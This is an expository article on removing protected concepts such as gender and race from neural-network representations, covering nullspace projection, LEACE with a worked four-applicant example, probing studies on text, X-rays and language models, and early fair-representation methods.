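# Why fairness and interpretability give reasons to remove unwanted concepts from model representations

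## What it means for a model to encode a concept, and to have it removed

Concept removal, often called concept erasure in the literature, means editing the vectors inside a neural network so that classifiers can no longer use them to predict a chosen property of the input, such as a person's gender. Researchers in algorithmic fairness remove attributes like gender or race from the vectors a model uses to make decisions about jobs or loans, so that the decisions don't depend on those attributes. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs, remove a property to see whether the outputs change. If they do, the network was probably relying on that property. The two groups share a vocabulary and most of their algorithms, and a single dataset of biographies can illustrate both uses.

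### A classifier for biographies

For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 short English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with a name followed by an occupation, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). A classifier has to predict the occupation, so they removed the opening sentence, which states it. Their invented example is Nancy Lee, a registered nurse. The classifier has to predict "nurse" from the rest of her biography, which says that she graduated from Lehigh University in 1998 and has years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. Each biography also has a binary gender label, which the researchers inferred from the pronouns. They concede that this label erases people who fit neither value.

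A network cannot compute with words directly, so it turns the biography into a list of numbers, called a vector. Each layer then computes a new vector from the one before. The vector at a given layer is the model's representation of the biography; "embedding" and "activations" mean the same thing here. The simplest representation in *Bias in Bios* has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, which is 1 if the word occurs in the biography and 0 if not. Later work often uses BERT, a language model from Google, whose base version produces 768 numbers for a text. Whatever the representation, the last step is usually linear. For each profession, the classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. It then picks the profession with the highest total.

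A concept is a labelled property of inputs, such as gender, race or a word's part of speech. It is a protected attribute if a decision should not depend on it, as with gender in the biographies. To test whether the vectors encode gender, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, on the vectors and their gender labels, without the text. If half the biographies are of women, always guessing the same gender is right 50% of the time, so a probe that is right 80% of the time on biographies not used in training shows that the representation encodes gender.

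A model can encode a concept without using it. The profession classifier might give no weight to the direction in which women's and men's vectors differ. A probe would still detect gender in the representation, but the classifier's predictions would not depend on it.

Deleting a protected attribute from the input may not stop a model from using it, because other features, called proxies, can still predict it. De-Arteaga and colleagues "scrubbed" first names, pronouns and titles such as Mr and Ms from the text. After scrubbing, the words most predictive of gender included "women", "husband" and "mother", and the neural classifier gave "women" more weight in predicting occupations than it had when the pronouns were there. According to the American Civil Liberties Union article *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Amazon's experimental hiring tool marked down graduates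 of certain women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's". In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject the idea that a model becomes fair by ignoring the protected attribute, because of what they call "redundant encodings" of that attribute in other features.

### Measures of fairness

Suppose a recruiter uses the classifier to find surgeons among 100 women, 10 of whom are surgeons, and 100 men, 40 of whom are. The classifier finds 8 of the 10 female surgeons and 32 of the 40 male surgeons. It also wrongly labels 9 of the 90 other women and 6 of the 60 other men as surgeons.

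Demographic parity demands equal rates of positive decisions across groups. With $\hat Y$ for the decision and $A$ for the protected attribute,

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1).$$

The recruiter receives 17 women and 38 men, so parity fails. Parity is stricter than the "four-fifths rule" that US regulators apply to hiring, as *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) points out. Under that rule, every group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. The women's rate is about 45% of the men's.

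Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, compares only people whose true profession is the same. With $Y$ for the truth,

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y), \quad y \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The recruiter's classifier satisfies equalised odds because it recognises 80% of surgeons in both groups (the true-positive rate) and mislabels 10% of everybody else as surgeons in both groups (the false-positive rate). It still violates demographic parity, because surgeons are more common among the men and so it selects a larger share of them. Even a perfect classifier, which would select exactly the 10 women and 40 men who are surgeons, would violate demographic parity, and Hardt and colleagues count that against parity as a definition of fairness.

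Work on the biographies mostly reports the true-positive-rate gap, the difference between groups in how often people who truly belong to a class are recognised as such. For surgeons, the simplest classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues recognised 71% of the men and 54.5% of the women, a gap of 16.5 points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of the surgeons the classifier found, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a profession even more male than it is. To get one figure for all 28 occupations, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, take the root mean square of the gaps:

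$$\mathrm{GAP}^{\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C} \mathrm{GAP}_y^2},$$

where $C$ is the set of occupations. Squaring keeps opposite gaps from cancelling. Three occupations with gaps of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 have an average gap of zero and a root mean square of 0.16.

### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* also contains the removal method that most later work takes as its baseline. It starts from a linear probe for gender, which multiplies the vector $x$ by a vector of weights $w$ and adds a constant. Such a probe responds only to the part of $x$ that lies along $w$. Subtracting that part,

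$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

makes $w \cdot x' = 0$ for every biography, and the probe now returns the same answer for all of them. The vectors for which $w \cdot x = 0$ form the probe's nullspace, and the edit projects each point onto it.

One round is rarely enough, because gender is encoded in many directions. The procedure therefore trains a new probe on the edited vectors, projects out the direction it found, and repeats until no linear probe does better than always guessing the larger group. Each round removes one dimension when the concept has two values. On the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used 100 probes for the word-count vectors and 300 for BERT. They then froze the network and retrained only its last layer on the edited vectors, because the old weights no longer fitted them.

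For fairness, it also matters whether a probe can predict gender within a single profession. A probe can fail across the whole dataset but succeed among nurses alone, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained each probe on the biographies of one randomly chosen profession.

The procedure aims for linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess. However, a nonlinear probe can readily recover the attribute, as Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) stress in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. Erasure can fail through leakage, where a new classifier can still recover information about the concept, or through collateral damage, where the edit removes other information. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measure both by training probes on the edited vectors, one for the removed concept and others for concepts that should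 have survived.

### The equal-means theorem

Nullspace projection finds its directions by trial. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that the search is unnecessary: a concept is linearly guarded exactly when all groups have the same mean vector. With $X$ for the representation and $Z$ for the concept, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every group } i.$$

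It amounts to zero covariance between every coordinate of the representation and the concept, or $\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$.

A linear probe's average output over all the women equals its output at the women's mean vector, and the same holds for the men. Training scores the probe with a loss, a penalty for wrong answers. The usual losses are convex, which means that the average penalty over a group is never smaller than the penalty at the group's average output. So the probe's loss on the real vectors is at least as high as it would be if each vector were replaced by its group's mean. If the two means coincide, that replacement makes everyone's vector identical, so the probe can't achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, tilting the probe slightly along the line between them gives a lower standard cross-entropy loss than the best constant guess.

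Here, "better than a constant guess" means having a lower loss. For example, if three women are at 1, 1 and −2 on a line and three men are at −1, −1 and 2, both means are 0, so the theorem applies and no linear probe can beat a constant on squared error or cross-entropy. But a threshold at 0 still classifies four of the six people correctly, and if it is used as a decision rule, it selects two women and one man. Equal means guarantee that every linear scorer gives both groups the same average score, but they don't guarantee equal selection rates.

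Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, had already noticed that outliers cause problems, because they judged removal by the number of misclassifications. They still recommended working with the means. Their method, Mean Projection, removes the single direction that runs from one group's mean to the other's. On word vectors, it did in one step what took nullspace projection 10 to 15 steps.

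### LEACE

Many edits make the means equal, including replacing every vector with zeros. Belrose and colleagues found a closed-form formula for the linear edit that does this while moving the points as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), has three steps.

1. Whiten the data: stretch and squeeze the cloud of points until it has the same spread in every direction and no two coordinates correlate.
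2. Project out, at a right angle, the directions that still covary with the concept.
3. Unwhiten: undo the stretching.

In one line,

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W \,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

The whitening matrix $W$ is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of $X$, $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening, and $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ picks out the part of a whitened vector that covaries with the concept. Gender labels are needed to fit the formula, but not to apply it to a new biography.

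Earlier linear methods projected at a right angle in the original space because this moves each point to the nearest spot on a given surface. But the theorem fixes only the direction to delete, not the surface, and a slanted projection can delete the same direction while moving the points less.

### Four applicants

In this example, each applicant has a skill score and a gender signal. The two women have the values (2, 1) and (4, 1), and the two men have (0, −1) and (2, −1). The women's mean is (3, 1) and the men's is (1, −1), so the difference between the means points along (1, 1). Subtracting the overall mean, (2, 0), gives (0, 1) and (2, 1) for the women and (−2, −1) and (0, −1) for the men.

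Mean Projection, taken about the overall mean, removes each point's component along (1, 1). For a point $(a, b)$ that component is $\tfrac{a+b}{2}(1, 1)$, so the four components are 0.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −0.5 times (1, 1). Their squared lengths are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 2.5.

For LEACE, the variance of skill is 2, the variance of the gender signal is 1 and their covariance is 1. The whitening matrix and its inverse are

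$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{+} = \frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Up to a common factor of $1/\sqrt5$, whitening sends the women to (−1, 3) and (3, 1) and the men to (−3, −1) and (1, −3). The women's mean is now (1, 2) and the men's is (−1, −2). Along the line through these two means, each woman's component is (1, 2) and each man's is (−1, −2). Subtracting these components leaves one woman and one man at (−2, 1) and the other two at (2, −1). Unwhitening turns these points into (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and adding back the overall mean gives (1, 0) and (3, 0) in both groups.

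| Applicant | Original | Right-angle projection | Squared move | LEACE | Squared move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | (2, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Woman | (4, 1) | (2.5, −0.5) | 4.5 | (3, 0) | 2 |
| Man | (0, −1) | (1.5, 0.5) | 4.5 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Man | (2, −1) | (2.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | (3, 0) | 2 |
| Mean | | | 2.5 | | 2.0 |

Both edits make the women indistinguishable from the men. LEACE also keeps the two members of each group 2 apart, as they were, while the right-angle projection reduces this distance to about 1.4. But LEACE lowers each woman's skill score by one point and raises each man's by one, so a woman who scored 4 and a man who scored 2 now have the same representation. Skill was a proxy for gender because it differed between the groups on average, and no linear edit can equalise the group means without changing it.

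Nullspace projection fares worst on these four points if the probe is a support vector machine, the linear classifier that separates groups by the widest gap. The widest gap here runs between (2, 1) and (2, −1), so the first round deletes only the gender signal. The women's skill scores are still 2 and 4 and the men's 0 and 2, so a cut at 3 still classifies three of the four applicants' genders correctly. A second round deletes skill, which leaves all four applicants at the same point, with no information about gender or anything else. A different probe could have found the direction (1, 1) in the first round. Haghighatkhah and colleagues attribute the weakness to the support vector machine's reliance on the points at the edge of each group, regardless of the rest.

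### From word vectors to nonlinear methods

Early work on concept removal dealt with vectors for single words. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that in word vectors trained on Google News, the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "computer programmer" to "homemaker". They located a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he" and removed it from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", but kept it in words such as "queen" and "father". Other researchers used adversarial training, which trains a network to produce vectors from which a second network cannot predict the attribute, but newly trained classifiers could often still recover it. In 2020, nullspace projection replaced the hand-picked pairs with directions learned from labelled data. LEACE followed in 2023 with a proof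 and a formula, and on BERT's vectors for the biographies it narrowed the true-positive-rate gaps with a small loss of accuracy. Much of the work since then has been on nonlinear removal. For example, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train encoders to suppress both linear and nonlinear dependence on the attribute.

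## Evidence that models encode concepts their task does not need

Both arguments for concept removal assume that networks keep information their task does not need. If a network trained to detect pneumonia kept only what it needed, its vectors might contain nothing about race to erase. Researchers have found race, gender and age in the representations of networks trained on quite different tasks, but it is harder to show that the networks use this information.

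### How an unwanted concept gets in

A concept may correlate with the label. In the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected, most surgeons are men, so gender helps predict profession. Training pushes a model to use any information that lowers its error, whether or not anyone would defend that information as a reason for the decision.

Models can also encode a concept they don't need because the input contains proxies for it, even if the concept and the label are unrelated. For example, slang can indicate both a writer's mood and their dialect, so a network that encodes slang to predict mood also encodes some information about dialect.

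A network may also acquire the concept from pretraining. Most current systems start from a model trained on a general task, such as predicting missing words. Keeping track of the surgeon's gender helps a model fill the gap in "the surgeon took off ___ gloves". A company that adapts such a model to sort CVs also gets the gender information.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed the sentence vectors for the tense of the main verb. To measure how much pretraining contributes, they compared networks that started from pretrained word vectors with networks that started from random ones. For one typical network, the probe's accuracy was 82.5% with pretrained vectors and 61.4% with random ones, compared with 50% for guessing. So most of the information about tense came from pretraining,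 though the network still encoded some without it.

### Race in the vectors of tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, gave an early demonstration with protected attributes. They deleted the emojis from tweets and trained a network to predict from the remaining words whether the emojis had been happy or unhappy. An encoder turned each tweet into a vector, and a classifier predicted the sentiment from that vector. They used no race labels in training. They also balanced the data so that each racial group had written half the positive tweets and half the negative ones, which meant that race did not help predict sentiment.

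They then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the "attacker", to predict the author's race from the vectors. It was right on 64.5% of tweets outside its training set, against 50% for guessing. A network trained from the start to predict race, with access to the words, reached 83.9%. The sentiment encoder had therefore discarded much, but not all, of the racial signal.

Real data are rarely balanced, so Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment with skewed data. In their example, men write 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. They kept the attacker's own data balanced, because with that skew it could be right 80% of the time using sentiment alone, by guessing "man" for every positive tweet and "woman" for every negative one. They also ran a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user.

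| Task of the encoder | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, balanced data | Attacker's accuracy, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 73.5% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 73.8% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 64.0% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 59.7% |

Skewing the data raised the leakage of race from the sentiment encoder by nine points. Sentiment accuracy also rose, from 67.4% to 79.5%, as one would expect if the classifier had started to use dialect to predict sentiment.

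Elazar and Goldberg also tested DeepMoji, a public encoder that other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis fits a text. Classifiers recovered race from its vectors with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age with 67.1%, about as well as the networks they had trained directly on those attributes. Adversarial training reduced the leakage from their own encoders but did not eliminate it.

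The figures for race call for some caution because an algorithm assigned the race labels using each author's location and choice of words. In effect, the labels separate African-American English from Standard American English. Elazar and Goldberg call this an extreme case, since the language predicts the label almost by construction. People assigned the gender and age labels after consulting the authors' LinkedIn profiles, and those attributes leaked less.

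### Race in medical images

Possible proxies are easier to see in text than in X-rays, and radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. The results for chest X-rays held up on images from a different hospital system than the training data.

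Gichoya and colleagues then looked for a proxy for race that could explain the networks' predictions. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and the patient's diagnoses with at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body shape reached 0.65, far below what the networks achieved from the images. Removing the brightest parts of the images, where bone shows up, made little difference. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They still did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, and they did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

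Race is harder to predict from some kinds of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted age and sex accurately but race less well, and their race predictions did not generalize well between institutions. The networks seemed to predict race through other characteristics that differ between the groups. However, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

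Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race. Their experiments show that the images contain information about race, and hence that every diagnostic network has access to it, but not that a diagnostic network keeps it.

More direct evidence comes from CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and their accompanying reports, without disease labels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, froze the model and trained linear probes on its vectors for 480 X-rays. The probes identified female patients with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with an AUC of 0.94, and Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. Three experienced radiologists identified sex fairly well from the same images, but were barely better than chance at identifying race.

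### Race and ethnicity cues in open language models

A probe can't show which parts of the network put a concept into a vector. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for those parts in three small open language models, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1. They used machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them toxic, and sentences from hospital notes. Some of the hospital sentences state the patient's race, while others only hint at it, for instance by saying that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter.

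They began with linear probes on the last layer's vectors, averaged over all the words of a text. On the statements about minorities, the probes picked the right one of four groups 75% to 78% of the time. On the hospital notes, with three groups, they were right 90% to 94% of the time if the note stated the race and 76% to 82% if the note only hinted at it. The scores on hints are more informative, because the model has to connect a language or a country with a race, while high scores are expected when the text names the group.

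The next step was to find the responsible neurons. In these models, part of each layer works by adding up fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by how active the neuron is:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j,$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the activity of neuron $j$ and $v_j$ is its fixed vector. A neuron whose $v_j$ points the same way as the probe's direction for a group pushes the representation towards that group. Hu and colleagues ranked the neurons in the last four layers by the angle between the two vectors and took the top 20. They then translated each neuron's vector into the words it makes more likely, and kept the neurons whose words clearly fitted the group.

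No single neuron represented a race. In Llama, one neuron favoured "Chinese" and "Beijing", and another favoured surnames such as Huang and Wang. Neurons associated with Native Americans favoured "colonial" in all three models, and some of those associated with Black people favoured slurs or words about slavery. The neurons Hu and colleagues found using explicit statements of race only partly overlapped with those they found using hints. The neurons also did not respond only to their own group. Those for Latino cues were fairly selective in Qwen and Llama, but those for Asian and Native American cues were often weak or even less active on texts about their own group.

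To test whether the neurons mattered, Hu and colleagues asked each model to guess a patient's race from a note that contained only hints. Each model tended to make a particular mistake. Llama, for example, classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian; many of the White patients in these notes were Russian speakers. Hu and colleagues then reversed the effect of the neurons for the wrongly predicted group, at five times their strength. When they did this to neurons found from explicit statements, the usual mistake disappeared in all three models, and accuracy on those cases rose to 100% in Qwen, 75% in Mistral and about 80% in Llama. Intervening on neurons found from hints removed only part of the bias. Increasing the strength further did not help, and at twenty times the strength, 63% of Qwen's answers no longer named a valid category.

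The samples for two of the models are small, since Qwen had made the mistake only 27 times and Mistral 16 times. The task was also to guess race, which the models could hardly have done without the concept. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis or a choice of treatment. Their results show that racial information is spread over many units and mixed with geography, language and names, so switching off a few neurons does not remove it.

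### Anonymised CVs

Employers often delete names and other identifying details from CVs before screening them. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested the details that remain. They collected 100 job descriptions from Singapore and had a language model write a suitable CV for each, with no name. They then added a section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, which they varied to suggest a man or woman of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian background. For example, a Malay candidate might volunteer at a mosque, and a man might build computers as a hobby. Each job had five variants for each of these eight groups, which made 4,100 CVs including the 100 originals. All CVs for the same job had the same qualifications.

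Tan and colleagues asked language models to infer each candidate's gender and ethnicity. They report F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if a model finds most members of a group and is usually right when it assigns someone to that group. The average F1 across groups ranged from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender and from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity, depending on the model.

They also deleted the added details one category at a time and tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on what was left.

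| Details left in the CV | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.472 |
| Languages | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.861 |
| All four | 0.980 |

Gender could be recovered from several weak hints combined. For ethnicity, languages alone were enough. The score stayed at about 0.97 or higher until Tan and colleagues deleted the languages too, then fell to 0.130, roughly what a model would get by always naming the same group. They always deleted the languages last, so the other details could still be strong evidence of ethnicity, as volunteering at a mosque presumably is.

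The markers are deliberately stereotypical, and 32 human volunteers identified gender and ethnicity from them just as well, scoring 0.96 for gender and 1.00 for ethnicity. These attributes would be harder to infer from ordinary CVs. Tan and colleagues also prompted the models to name the attributes, which shows that the models can infer them when asked but doesn't show whether they do so unprompted.

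The hiring experiments come closer to that. Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare each CV with the version that lacked the extra section, without mentioning gender or ethnicity. A model that ignored irrelevant details would prefer each version half the time. Averaged over the models, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 6.5 percentage points when the models gave no reasons for their choice. CVs with Chinese male markers most often came first, and those with Indian markers did worst. Since the qualifications were identical, the added details must have caused the difference. It is less clear that they did so by suggesting an ethnicity, since a recruiter might value a robotics club for its own sake. Tan and colleagues therefore also ran a test that varied only the stated language, on jobs that didn't require any particular language. The version associated with Chinese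 candidates won most often in all four models tested. But a model could regard Mandarin as a useful skill in Singapore, so this test doesn't quite settle the question either.

### What a probe can show

Most of this evidence consists of a new classifier that succeeds in predicting the concept. But a classifier with enough capacity can learn a good deal by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a verb and "ran" always as an adjective, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. The tags follow no linguistic rule, so the only way to get them right is to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's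 selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because this probe could memorise nearly anything, its accuracy was weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags.

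*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation cannot contain information about random tags. Each tag depends on the word's identity, which representations usually encode, so a high score on the control task does not necessarily come from the probe alone. But control tasks are still used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes.

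Information that takes a powerful probe to extract is still a leakage risk, because a later stage of the system might extract it too. But it is weaker evidence of how the network itself operates, because a probe more powerful than the network's last layer may find information that the layer could never have used.

Even a perfectly selective probe can't show whether a network uses the property it detects. Ravichander and colleagues tested this by making a property useless for the task. They trained a network to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help with the decision. They trained a second network on equally many pairs of mixed tense and probed both networks for tense. The probe was 82.8% accurate on the first network and 82.9% accurate on the second. Results were similar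 for whether the subject or object was singular or plural, and for networks that started from random word vectors, though accuracies were lower overall with random vectors.

Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks to tell whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer, and a probe could detect it in the networks' vectors well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors kept less of this information. Apparently, a network with more capacity than its task needs retains some information because nothing in its training makes the network discard it.

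The same problem arose with the X-rays. In a preliminary version of their study, Gichoya and colleagues froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new last layer to predict race. Because this succeeded, they concluded that the network was likely to rely on race in its diagnoses. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), Glocker, Jones and colleagues repeated the test with comparison networks that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays. One was trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and another was untrained, with random weights.

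| Network beneath the new layer | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs did as well as the one trained to detect disease. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a positive result is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses race. They compare the method to a medical test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

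Some evidence, however, suggests that classifiers sometimes use the attributes they encode. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained many disease classifiers with different settings and measured how well a new last layer on each could predict age, race or sex. The more strongly a classifier encoded the attribute, the more its error rates differed between the groups, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 for the combinations of disease and attribute that they highlight. But this is a correlation between models, so some feature of the training could increase both the encoding and the gap in error rates.

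Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested separately whether models encode patient attributes and whether diagnostic classifiers use them. They took the vectors that six pretrained models produce for some 230,000 chest X-rays and subtracted the part that a linear regression on a given attribute explained. Then they retrained a linear classifier for each of ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and measured how far its AUC fell. Sex was the easiest attribute to read from the vectors, with an AUC of 0.942, yet subtracting it lowered the AUC for the findings by less than 0.001. Subtracting race, which was readable with an AUC of 0.83, lowered it by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but subtracting it lowered the AUC for the findings by 0.018, about twelve times as much as race.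 The classifiers' dependence on an attribute was much more closely related to how strongly the attribute was associated with the findings in the patients' records than to how readable it was. The subtraction was linear, however, and a small nonlinear network could still read sex and race from the edited vectors, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. A diagnostic system with a nonlinear final stage could therefore still use both.

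## The fairness case: a decision cannot use what the representation lacks

The chest X-ray studies showed that it is hard to establish whether a network uses a protected attribute. The fairness argument for concept removal is that we don't need to find out if we remove the attribute from the representation. If a representation contains no information about gender, nothing the network computes from it can depend on gender, however the rest of the network works.

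### The argument

Supporters of removal reason as follows.

1. A decision about a person should not depend on a protected attribute such as gender.
2. Deleting the attribute from the input does not prevent such dependence, because proxies remain.
3. An output can hold no more information about a concept than the representation from which the model computes it.
4. So if the representation holds no information about the attribute, no later decision can depend on it.
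5. Anyone who accepts the first premise therefore has a reason to remove the attribute from the representation.

The biographies illustrate the second premise. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns, their classifier gave more weight to the word "women".

The third premise is a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. The mutual information between two variables, written $I$, measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. If a model computes its decision $\hat Y$ from the representation $X$ alone, and $Z$ is the protected attribute, then

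$$I(\hat Y; Z) \le I(X; Z).$$

Processing can lose information about $Z$ or make it easier to read, but it can't add any.

If the vectors contain no information about gender, any region of the vector space contains the same share of the women as of the men. A hiring rule amounts to hiring everyone whose vector falls in some region, so it must select the same share of each group. Adding layers or changing the rule only changes the region. *LEACE* justifies erasure on the grounds that a model can't use a concept unless its outputs carry information about it, and the outputs can't carry any if the hidden states have none.

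The conclusion covers only decisions based on the representation alone. If a recruiter sees a model's score next to the applicant's name, gender can still influence the decision through the name. The guarantee is also one of demographic parity, which has a drawback that Hardt and colleagues pointed out. If surgeons are more common among the men, a classifier cannot identify surgeons perfectly from vectors that contain no information about gender. Equalized odds can be guaranteed with a weaker condition, that the vectors carry no information about gender among surgeons or among non-surgeons.

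Removing all the information about an attribute is difficult, and *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) describes this as a serious problem for deterministic networks with one-to-one activation functions. If every input leads to a different vector, one could in principle recover the input from the vector, including any proxies for the attribute. Adding randomness or rounding the vectors coarsely can destroy information, but most researchers only require that classifiers of a certain kind can't find the attribute. The argument then holds only if those classifiers are at least as capable as the part of the model that comes next.

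### Fair representations before language models

The hope that one cleaned representation could make many decisions fair goes back to *Learning Fair Representations* by Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), who thought such a representation could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". They built on a proposal by Cynthia Dwork and others in which an impartial party, perhaps a regulator, would convert people's records into new representations, and vendors would train whatever classifiers they liked on those.

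Their method assigns each person at random to one of $K$ prototypes, which are points in the same space as the records. Nearby prototypes are more likely than distant ones. Training moves the prototypes to minimise

$$L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y,$$

where $L_z$ measures how differently the two groups spread over the prototypes, $L_x$ how badly the prototypes reconstruct the original records, and $L_y$ the error in predicting the label. The three $A$s set the balance. If $L_z$ is zero, a person's prototype gives no clue to their group.

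The promise about "any" classifier holds if a vendor receives only the prototype drawn for each person. If the vendor receives the vector of $K$ probabilities instead, only the group means of these vectors are equal. This is the condition in the equal-means theorem, and equal means constrain only linear classifiers.

Zemel and colleagues tried the method on census records of 45,222 adults, with gender as the protected attribute and income above $50,000 as the label. For every prototype, the share of women mapped to it was within 0.27 percentage points of the share of men. They also reused the representation for a different task, predicting age with an ordinary linear classifier. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than that of a classifier trained on the raw records, while the gap between women's and men's rates of positive predictions was more than 97% smaller. They conceded that eliminating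 every such gap may be the wrong aim where the outcome correlates with group membership.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced the prototypes with adversarial training. The encoder trains in turns with an adversary, a network that learns to predict the protected attribute. The encoder learns to make the adversary fail while keeping the vector useful for reconstructing the record and predicting the label. On the census data and on hospital records, this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity than the prototypes for most of the weightings Edwards and Storkey tried. But training was unstable, because the encoder gets almost no signal about how to improve if the adversary is too good, and an uninformative signal if it is too weak.

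Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) proved in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* that no decision rule that uses a representation can have a demographic-parity gap larger than the best adversary's score. An adversary's score is the share of women it identifies correctly, plus the share of men, minus one, so guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1. The paper's example is a data owner who sells representations to vendors, some of whom are indifferent to fairness and some of whom want to discriminate.

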